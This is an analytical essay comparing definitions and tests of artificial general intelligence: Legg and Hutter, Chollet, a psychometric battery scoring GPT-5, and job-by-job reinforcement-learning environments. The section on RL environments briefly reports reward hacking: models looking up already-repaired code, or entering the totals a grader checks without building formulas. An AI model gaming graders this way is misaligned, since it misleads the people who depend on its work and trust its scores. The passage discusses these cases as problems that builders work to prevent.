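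If the builders know the test will use the heads version, they can make an agent that always guesses two and scores almost perfectly without learning anything. The same agent will win almost nothing in the tails version. To do well in both, an agent has to let earlier tosses affect its later guesses. A list of Atari games doesn't require this, because the picture shows at once which game it is, and a switch can load the right network. Legg and Hutter's range includes endless sets of environments that start alike and then require different actions, so an agent can do well across them only by working out from what happens which environment it is in.

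This shows only that the agent must behave as a learner does, and a table like Block's could do that too. Because the weights shrink and the rewards are limited, nearly all of any agent's score comes from a finite number of environments and rounds. A large enough table could copy the best agent's actions in all of these and score almost as high, since Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings. As with the Turing test, such a table is unlikely in practice because of its size.

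Legg and Hutter distinguish their definition of intelligence from any test of it, using randomness as a comparison. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They advise defining the concept as strongly as possible and accepting that real tests will fall short of the definition. The same reasoning supports the dependence objection to a closed list.

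Real tests fall well short of this definition because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means roughly that a calculation can approach the value without showing how close it has come. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify their weighting. Chollet thinks the range is too wide. Human intelligence is adapted to the tasks people meet, and he sees no use in rating machines on all the others. Legg and Hutter themselves say they don't know how well a person would score.

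### Chollet: skill divided by what it cost

Chollet wanted a measure that accounts for how a system acquired its skill. He argues that a good human chess player must be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers may have supplied the skill through built-in knowledge or training data. Given enough recorded play, a table could "solve" any video game by answering each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one.

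He therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. A system shows *system-centric generalisation* when it handles situations it has not met before, and *developer-aware generalisation* when its developers have not met them either. When Agent57 handles a position in *Pong* that never came up in training, it shows system-centric generalisation. But its developers knew *Pong* well, so we can infer little from its success there about how it would handle something they had not foreseen.

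Chollet also separates the learner from what it produces. In his terms, a training algorithm for games is an "intelligent system", and the finished network for one game is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. On this view, the 57 Atari champions have no intelligence at all, and only the algorithm that produced them is a candidate. His measure applies to the learner:

I = Avg ( ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) )

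| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The learner's intelligence over a chosen scope, which is the set of tasks that count |
| Avg | The average over all tasks in the scope |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as good enough at the task |
| ω | The value the assessor places on reaching that level |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training; the sum Σ covers every curriculum that brings the learner up to θ |
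| p(C) | The probability that training takes that course |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how much the test demands beyond what the learner brought and what success in training required |
| P | Priors: how much of a solution the learner contains before training |
| E | Experience: how much relevant new information training offers it (no longer Legg and Hutter's set of environments) |

The last three are fractions of the information in a solution. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, the same idea as Legg and Hutter's K, and "H(x given y)" is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available for free. Let S be the shortest program that reaches skill θ in the test, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. L₀ is the learner before training, including everything its developers built in. Lₜ is the learner at step t of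 training, and Dₜ is the data it receives at that step. Then:

GD = H(S given R and L₀) / H(S)

P = (H(S) − H(S given L₀)) / H(S)

E = Σ (H(S given Lₜ) − H(S given Lₜ and Dₜ)) / H(S), with the sum running over all steps t

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD) with three points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test point at −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. GD measures how far the shortest rule that fits the training data falls short of what the test requires.

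L₀ appears in both GD and P, so what the developers built in raises the priors and also lowers the difficulty, because less of the solution remains to be found. A program whose developers wrote the whole solution has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it scores zero however well it performs. Block's machine would score close to zero for the same reason.

### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose two systems learn a new racing game, and both end up winning nine out of ten races on tracks they have never seen. System A's makers built in a lot of knowledge about steering and racing lines, and it then practised for 500 hours. System B started with very little built-in knowledge and practised for five hours. All figures here are invented. The shortest good solution, S, is 1,000 bits long, ω and θ are both set to 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum.

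| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Races won on new tracks | 90% | 90% |
| Bits of the solution built in | 600 | 100 |
| Relevant bits that training offered, counting repeats | 1,400 | 500 |
| Bits still missing, given what was built in and the best training-time program | 200 | 600 |
| Priors plus experience | 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.6 |
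| Chollet's score | 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 |

System A lacked only 400 bits, but training gave it 1,400. It learned slowly, so it needed the same information several times, and Chollet's formula counts every repetition. System B scores ten times as high. A factor of about 3.3 comes from its smaller priors and experience, and a factor of 3 comes from having to work out more for itself.

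If the two finished players earn the same reward in the racing game, that game adds the same amount to each player's total on Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure could distinguish the players only by their rewards in other environments.

Hours of play only roughly measure experience in Chollet's sense, which excludes time with nothing relevant to learn. Agent57's 41 years of *Skiing* must have included many descents that offered nothing relevant to learn.

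Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's priors would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and asking which needs the least experience to reach it. By this rule, MEME's algorithm is a more intelligent learner than Agent57's, since it reached the same benchmark in the same games with far less play. This comparison is still slightly imperfect, because MEME's designers could study where Agent57's training had been inefficient. The rule does not allow a comparison with the human testers, because their priors were so different.

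### Objections to Chollet's measure

In *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich objects that nobody can compute the quantities in the formula, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. If a program could estimate H(x) to within N bits for every x, subtracting N from its estimates would give a computable lower limit on H. By a known theorem, no such limit can rise above some fixed number, so H could not either. But H does grow without bound, because some sequences have no short description.

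Gurevich also points out that the fractions depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language may add a constant to every length. Theorists usually ignore such constants, but they can greatly change a ratio. In his example, a new language adds a million bits to both lengths, and a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

In the racing example, the same change raises the scores from 0.1 and 1.0 to about 500 and 1,670. System B's lead shrinks from a factor of 10 to 3.3 because both difficulties are now close to 1 and no longer separate the systems. A system that led only because of harder generalisation could fall behind. Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, settle on a single language with as little built-in information as possible. The scores would then be definite but still uncomputable.

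In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) tried to replace these quantities with ones that a computer can calculate. They write the solution to each task as a diagram of ready-made steps, and rate a task as harder the more its diagram differs from the nearest ones in the training set. Their "g-index" gives numerical scores for existing models, but it needs a reference solution for every task and covers only tasks that such diagrams can express.

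These objections damage the formula more than the idea behind it. Gurevich himself thinks Chollet's approach does not really depend on the mathematics, and researchers can count practice and list priors without it.

Deciding what counts as a prior is a harder problem. Chollet wants to count knowledge about the task against a system, but not good ways of learning, since those are the intelligence he hopes to measure. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge helps learning. Agent57's meta-controller looks like a way of learning. The agent's longest-horizon discount factor looks more like knowledge that some Atari games give rewards only at the end, though valuing distant rewards is useful far beyond Atari. Our estimate of how much Agent57 relies on its makers therefore depends on how we classify such choices.

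Efficiency may also be a virtue separate from intelligence. Gurevich doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, though he grants that doing so is one sign of it. He quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks what real phenomenon Chollet's model is meant to capture. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for guiding research, not that it is the one true definition.

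If one student becomes fluent in Japanese in two years and another in ten, we would call the first a quicker learner, but we wouldn't deny that the second can learn languages. Shanahan's definition of AGI, which requires breadth of learning but not speed, fits that judgement better than Chollet's measure does. Chollet also mentions that efficiency could be measured in computation, time, energy or risk instead of information, and a system may do well on one of these and badly on another. Agent57 used 41 years of play, but many copies of a game can run at once, so its training took less time than that.

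Slow learning, then, mostly makes training on Atari more expensive. Where practice is scarce, it limits what a system can learn. For example, an accountant can't practise a firm's first annual audit 181,000 times before doing it. Kapturowski and colleagues note that time and cost restrict the data available for many real problems.

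## A test battery taken from human psychology and applied to GPT-5

Nobody can calculate the measures of intelligence proposed by Chollet or by Legg and Hutter, but psychologists have scored human intelligence for more than a century with tests that take an hour or two. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests to give an AI system much the same tasks that psychologists give adults.

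### How the score works

The tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people do well, and assume that a single ability lies behind each group. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the result as a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, then a layer of broad abilities such as visual processing, then more than 80 narrow ones.

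Hendrycks and colleagues divide each of their ten broad abilities into smaller parts. Arithmetic, for example, is worth 2% of the total, half for sums with numbers of up to five digits and half for word problems. For inductive reasoning they use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and finds the missing piece. A system takes this test once in pictures and once in words. It gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, 1% from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2% from there upwards.

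| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
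| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the points GPT-5 loses have to do with perception. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven's test when they get the puzzles in words instead of pictures, and then beat most people. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the battery. GPT-5 gets none of the 4% for avoiding invented answers, either. The pass mark is an error rate below 5% on a set of obscure factual questions, and GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of them. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to deal with these weaknesses, but they think fixing the zero in memory storage will take a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024.

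No 2026 model has a published total. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page in August 2026. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found several proposed dimensions of general intelligence on which nobody had directly evaluated the model. The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025, not the systems that executives have since called AGI. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and he has said that newer models make him more confident of this forecast.

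### Tests that last a week

A language model scores zero for storing memories because its weights don't change during use and each session starts from scratch. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

Hendrycks and colleagues require the tester to ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off, so that a system can't pass these tests by using its context window. The tester might introduce the system to several fictional people and ask, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, which of them is the botanist. In another test, the tester teaches the system to clean up a certain kind of dataset by normalising the first column, removing the outliers from the second, and encoding the third with a particular dictionary. After a week's worth of experiences, the system has to remember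 this procedure when it is told to clean up such a dataset.

These are tests of learning, and engineers cannot train a system beforehand on a cipher that the tester makes up on the morning of the test. They could train it to remember new ciphers in general, but then it would have an ability to learn that it could use without them. The battery also specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep changing the examples. If a system passed the whole battery, an ordinary user could teach it something its makers had never heard of, and the system would still know it a week later, which answers part of the dependence objection.

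Only one of the ten points for memory storage is for learning procedures. Eight are for recalling things such as names, faces, stories and lists, and one is for keeping to a user's stated preferences. A system might remember a limerick and a three-step routine for a week and still be unable to learn bookkeeping, where each lesson builds on earlier ones and practice takes months. The tests also don't measure how much teaching the system needed. A perfect score would show that it can be taught and can remember, but not that it learns as widely and efficiently as people.

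A system that can't store any memories could still score 90%, because the other nine abilities make up 90% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. To pass Khoja's 95% threshold, a system must earn more than half the points for memory storage.

It is less clear how to judge a harness that saves notes and puts them back into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and document searches as "capability contortions", which use a strength to make up for a missing ability. They suggest a component that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in, one of several proposals for lasting memory. But much of their objection is practical, because long contexts take a lot of computation and fail when a job needs weeks of accumulated information.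 If saved notes did work for weeks, most of that objection would no longer apply, and it would be odd to fail the system for storing its memories outside its weights.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised intelligence* is the knowledge and skill built up through learning. Raven's puzzles are meant to measure fluid intelligence, and a vocabulary test measures crystallised intelligence.

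In people, fluid and crystallised intelligence usually go together. Cattell thought that people build up crystallised intelligence by applying their fluid intelligence to what they meet in school and life. If he was right, a large vocabulary is evidence that a person learned well and can still learn other things. Scores on very different tests are also correlated, which is why psychologists posit a general factor and can predict a good deal about a person from an hour's testing.

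GPT-4's scores departed sharply from this pattern. It earned 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. It also reportedly scored above 100, the human average, on an IQ test in 2023, the year it was released. A person with that IQ score would be expected to get far more than GPT-4's 27% on the full battery.

Different capabilities tend to rise together across AI systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that links this to the amount of computation used in pretraining. Pretraining is a simpler explanation than a general ability to learn new things during use, because more of it improves many skills at once, whether or not the finished model can learn others.

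*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* classes both of the battery's long-term memory abilities, storage and retrieval, as crystallised. That suits retrieval, which draws on what a system already knows, but it suits storage less well, because storage is part of how new knowledge crystallises. A model can therefore have a great deal of crystallised intelligence and no way to add to it, and GPT-5's profile looks much like this.

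### Why preparation spoils the inference

A little statistics shows how a test can reveal general ability in people but not in trained systems. Suppose that a score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: general ability G, a talent for this particular test T, and preparation for it P. Write V for the variance of each part, a measure of how much it differs from one test-taker to the next. For a test-taker who scores *d* points above average, the best estimate of general ability is above average by

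*d* × V(G) / (V(G) + V(T) + V(P))

| Invented figures | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of general ability, V(G) | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of talent for this test, V(T) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance of preparation, V(P) | 0.25 | 18.25 |
| Fraction in the formula | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Estimated general ability after scoring 4 points above average | 2 points above average | 0.2 points above average |

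The same score is ten times weaker as evidence about the AI system than about the person, even though general ability varies just as much among the systems as among the people. It is weaker because the systems differ more in how they were prepared. Ten years of school would not make a test less informative if everyone had spent ten similar years there. Few people practise for intelligence tests, and publishers try to keep the questions confidential, whereas one developer may train a model on a million similar puzzles and another on none. An assessor who knew how much preparation each system had received could allow for it. Chollet's formula is meant to do roughly this by accounting for priors and experience.

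Preparation can even change which kind of intelligence a test measures. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which the battery uses for adaptation, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number. The tester says only "right" or "wrong" and changes the rule without warning. Someone who has never heard of the test has to work out that there is a hidden rule, find it, and notice when it stops working. A model that has read about the test in pretraining may already know the three possible rules and expect them to change. If both make few errors, the person has shown fluid intelligence and the model may only have shown crystallised intelligence. (GPT-5 scored zero here anyway.)

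Hendrycks and colleagues write that reasoning tests predict people's other abilities but may not predict those of AI systems, so they give reasoning no extra weight and test every ability directly. They also keep their Raven's puzzles private and advise testers to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones. These precautions protect them from the crude mistake of inferring general ability from an IQ score.

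A system still has to generalise within each ability. A score above 95% on a public set of school word problems earns full marks for arithmetic, subject to checks for memorisation. Rewording the problems would expose a system that had memorised answers, but not one that had practised millions of problems of the same type. Such practice hardly matters for arithmetic, since teachers drill children in it too, but it does matter for on-the-spot reasoning, which is supposed to involve problems nobody has prepared the test-taker for.

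### The frozen-skills argument

Some sceptics think that no battery of this kind measures what is missing. Their *frozen-skills argument* is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little new data, so skills acquired slowly do not amount to it, however many a system has.

Sceptics often cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It first imitated recorded human games and then, by the sceptics' figures, played 60,000 years' worth of games against itself to reach Grandmaster level. Even a professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

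AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training stopped. Some leading players suspected that its results levelled off because each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, who kept meeting it and worked out how to beat it. A match of five games in one sitting suits a program with fixed weights, but over a hundred games in a month, a human opponent would have time to find patterns in its play. When we say someone can play *StarCraft*, we normally assume she will adjust after losing to a strange opening. The argument is that AlphaStar's skill was not quite the same, because it couldn't adjust in this way.

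On this view, more training data would not solve the problem, because for much human work the data does not exist. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, and businesses negotiate in private. Other work changes too quickly for old data to help. Continual learning would not be enough either, since a system could update its weights every minute and still learn thousands of times too slowly, which suggests that memory is not the only thing missing.

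Some of the supporting claims are now out of date. In late 2025, a proponent could still say that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name has since helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. AGI Society reports OpenAI's account that a stronger internal model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra formalised and verified it. NitroGen learned to play games from video, which contradicts the claim that AI cannot learn that way.

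The more serious weakness is the inference that a system learns slowly once trained because its training was slow. This is reasonable for AlphaStar, which could acquire new skills only through training. A language model can also learn in context, without any change to its weights, and may pick up a new task from one page of instructions however much text its pretraining took. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra completed unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline, so a model that is slow to train can learn quickly in use, at least in games of that kind.

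The argument now applies only to skills that a system can't learn within one context window, either because they take too much practice or because the system has to retain them for months. The system may still need a new training run to learn those skills, and then the lack of data matters. Developers can partly make up for the lack by paying experts to write training tasks, but the system then depends on people in the way the objection describes.

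Proponents of the argument have put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand, while Khoja gives even odds for 2028. Both sides agree that current models lack something important in the way they learn. Khoja and Hiscott treat it as one missing ability out of ten, which a single breakthrough could supply, but the argument's proponents consider it most of what general intelligence means.

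### The case that AGI has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. The four authors are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside their heads.

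They sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, which few people reach.

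The comment replies to the complaint that language models learn inefficiently by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but the two kinds of definition disagree about whether intelligence is the finished mastery or the talent that produced it, and the reply assumes it is the mastery. The analogy shows that slow learning can lead to real skill. But the slower master can still learn another game, such as bridge, so the analogy does not cover a system that stops acquiring skills when its makers stop training it.

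In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that infants learn to speak from far less data than language models do, so the two must be doing different things. Another commenter, David Duffy, doubts that a difference in quantity shows this, and he seems to be right. Even if the processes differ, a definition based on learning does not require a system to learn as babies do.

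Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not set their own goals and generally act only when a user prompts them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when consulted. Will Conner finds this far too hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and he sees no argument against this in the comment. The comparison seems a fair reply about goals, but it does not address transfer. If priests had to prepare the oracle separately for every subject, it might impress visitors for years without being generally intelligent.

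Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the definition itself. His counterexample is an enormous lookup table like Block's, which could do any task at a keyboard without being intelligent. He accepts that behaviour is evidence of intelligence but says we must weigh it with everything else we know. A glance is normally enough to tell that fruit in a shop is real, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, he argues, an answer that is evidence of intelligence in a human may not be evidence of it in a computer, given what we know about how engineers built it.

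This is the point about preparation again, and it is a good reply to the charge of bias against machines, because it is reasonable to treat the same score differently when the test-takers prepared differently. But Maudlin goes too far when he dismisses the size of the lookup table. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent. If we are looking for the best explanation of the outputs, it matters a great deal that a physical machine can't be looking them all up. Someone who suspects that a fruit is an imitation can cut it open, and the equivalent for a language model is to give it a task that its makers did not prepare it for.

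*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, makes the related complaint that claims like this one confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Marcus also co-authored the battery on which GPT-5 scored 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a performance definition. It failed under Chollet's approach and under the battery, even though its comparison with a well-educated adult came from the battery.

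Chen and colleagues could answer that they chose a performance definition. They would then need no evidence about learning as such, but they would still have to show that models can do "almost all" of what people can do. Remembering a new coworker's name until next week and following a procedure that someone explained on Monday are cognitive tasks that nearly everyone can do, and GPT-5 scored zero on the whole group of tests that includes them. Chen and colleagues would have to show either that newer models can do such tasks, with or without notes, or that a person who could do none of them could still do almost everything.

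## Language models trained job by job

When a language model lacks a skill and can't learn it in use, its developer can train the next version to have it. AI companies now do this for coding, web browsing, bookkeeping and much other office work. This is the closest real counterpart to the imagined system, whose engineers kept adding whatever it couldn't do, although these companies start with a pretrained model that already has many skills nobody set out to teach it. A speaker in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says the problem for the leading laboratories is how to cover "all the worlds, all the apps and all the tasks in the economy". The "worlds" are the documents and messages that surround a piece of work.

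### How a laboratory adds a skill

Suppose a company wants its model to build financial forecasts in a spreadsheet.

1. Finance professionals write the tasks. One task might supply three years of a shop chain's accounts and ask for a five-year cash forecast. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, such contractors also write expected solutions and specify what earns a reward.
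2. Engineers build an *environment*, the software in which the model practises. Here it is a working copy of Excel, with files to open and cells to fill. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for an article with the research organisation Epoch AI, report that one such environment may support hundreds of tasks.
3. The builders add a *grader*, which scores each attempt automatically. If the task is a table of revenue by region, the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A forecast can be good in many ways, so a second language model may mark it against a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer must contain.
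4. The model attempts each task dozens of times, and reinforcement learning makes the approaches that scored well more likely.
5. Staff inspect the results, repair faulty tasks and graders, and replace tasks that have become too easy.

In one common method for step 4, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and two succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is about 0.03. The successes are 0.97 above it and the failures 0.03 below, so training strongly reinforces what the model did in the successes and slightly discourages what it did in the failures. If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

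Someone has to keep the tasks at the right difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. In 64 attempts, a model with a 2% success rate will succeed at least once about 73% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% rate will do so only 6% of the time. Once the model passes a task in about 70% of attempts, staff might drop it and move on to harder ones, much as a good teacher would.

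The builders worry most about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Some coding models, for example, were supposed to repair a program but looked up later versions that already contained the repair. A model building a spreadsheet might type in the totals the grader checks for and leave out the formulas. Making a grader that models can't fool takes many rounds of checking.

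### What the work costs

Public figures for this market come mostly from around the beginning of 2026, when it was growing fast.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation for training on one task | About $2,400 |
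| One supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The figure for computation comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes 64 attempts at each task, averaging 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. Each task therefore costs $480 per training run, and a developer may use it in five runs. Mechanize sells environments and wants developers to pay more for good ones, but it reasons sensibly that a bad task wastes the computation spent on it.

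Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, and report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. They believe Surge, which hires out experts to write tasks and solutions, has annual revenue of nearly $1 billion. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Even that is far less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

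In coding, software already writes many of the tasks. One public project started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to existing programs. It kept those that came with a clear description of the problem and with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the project ended up with 21,336 usable tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train one model. This is possible because programmers routinely leave behind a problem, its solution and a way of checking it, which accountants and biologists seldom do.

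### The case that people do the learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI "does not learn by itself" and that its learning is "outsourced" to human experts. They describe an assembly line of engineers and data scientists who, for each stage of training, collect and filter the data and devise a separate measure of success.

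They contrast this with a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and imagine what it could do, switching between these as it suits her. Machine learning has separate methods for learning from observation and learning from action, and experts find the order to apply them in by trial and error. Once in use, the finished model learns "essentially *nothing*". More training data can't fully make up for this, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases missing from the data. An accounting model trained on every standard layout may still encounter a firm that reorganised its books last week.

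"Nothing" is too strong, since the model can learn that firm's layout in context, but the description of training is accurate. In the spreadsheet example, people noticed the missing skill, chose the exercises, set the marking scheme and decided when to move on.

As a remedy, Dupoux and colleagues propose a system with one component that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a controller that chooses between them and selects the data. The controller would take over the filtering and sequencing that engineers now do by hand. An outer process modelled on evolution would tune the controller and the starting state of the other two components. People would have to set up that process, so even this autonomous learner would get its way of learning from its makers. The three researchers therefore do not object to a system being made by people, provided it can then direct its own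 learning.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes the economic version of the case. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, is not the Patel who wrote about environments with Kourabi. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that."

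Patel thinks this misses the point. The scientist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task specific to that laboratory. She is valuable because nobody needs to build a training pipeline for each task. He thinks every job is full of such tasks, and they differ from person to person and from day to day, so no fixed set of trained skills could automate even one job.

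He also argues that training models in advance to use Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He reads the companies' spending as a sign of what they expect, because a model doesn't need to make consultants' slides to do AI research.

That inference is weak, because a company that expects a self-directed learner in three years may still buy a $20,000 environment that pays for itself in three months. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that training on a great many tasks will produce a model that learns on the job. Neither criticism affects the point about the laboratory's slides, which concerns what a model has to do, not what its developer believes.

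### Training or explaining: an invented comparison

Suppose a laboratory has two ways to get a model to recognise its macrophages. It can order a training run, or the biologist can spend ten minutes explaining what to look for and twenty correcting the model's first attempts. All figures are invented, and everyone's time costs $100 an hour.

| Invented figures | Training run | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
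| Biologist's time | 100 hours labelling slides: $10,000 | Half an hour: $50 |
| Engineer's time | 40 hours: $4,000 | None |
| Computation | $6,000 | Negligible |
| **One small task** | **$20,000** | **$50** |
| 200 small tasks in a year | $4,000,000 | $10,000 |

If an assistant who did all 200 tasks would cost $100,000 a year, replacing her with training runs would cost 40 times as much. Explaining everything to the model would cost a tenth of her salary. Changing any single figure by a factor of two or three would not reverse the result.

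The comparison assumes that the explanation works. Telling a macrophage from a lookalike depends partly on having seen many, and the biologist may be unable to describe how she does it. She could put example images into the context window, but a model might need more than would fit. Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI had no robust and efficient way to learn such skills.

It also assumes that the model retains the biologist's explanation from one day to the next. A training run here costs as much as 400 explanations, so if she had to repeat hers every working day, the explanations would cost more than the training run in under two years. A harness that saved her explanation and the example images would avoid most of the repetition.

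### Copying a skill to every user

Defenders of job-by-job training reply that a skill needs training only once, after which the developer can copy it to every user. A firm, by contrast, has to teach each new clerk to use Excel. If a million people use a model whose spreadsheet training cost $20,000, each user's share is two cents, far less than it would cost to explain the task. In the invented example, training becomes cheaper than explanation once more than 400 laboratories need exactly the same skill.

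Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills that are specific to one company or situation and may have only one user. He seems to be right about the macrophages, at least if the laboratory's slides are as unusual as the biologist thinks. If a model learned the task from a half-hour explanation, though, its saved notes could also be given to every other copy that needed them.

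A company might train a model to use Excel even if the model could have learned it from a manual, partly because the trained skill can be copied for many users. Buying an Excel training environment therefore doesn't prove that the model is a poor learner. But copying a skill for a million users doesn't make the model a good learner either, since they still have to wait for the developer to supply the next skill.

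### Whether training carries over to other tasks

The objection would be much weaker if training on some tasks made a model better at others, and there is some evidence that it does. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote at the end of 2025 that models trained on many kinds of checkable task spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to people. These presumably include splitting a problem into parts and checking each. Trainers don't have to write a separate exercise for every problem that such strategies help to solve.

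*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that two properties of a training environment mattered more than realism in preparing models for unfamiliar environments: how much information the model has to process at each step, and how much planning the tasks require. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, than training on ALFWorld, a more realistic simulation of household chores. Increasing the amount of information alone improved the model's results in other environments. This suggests that a model can learn skills from one task that help it with quite different ones.

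*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), however, found that reinforcement learning helps more in some unseen environments than in others. A new environment may require different background knowledge and change what the model can observe and do. Training in several environments, either in sequence or mixed together, helped substantially, and models trained in sequence kept their earlier skills.

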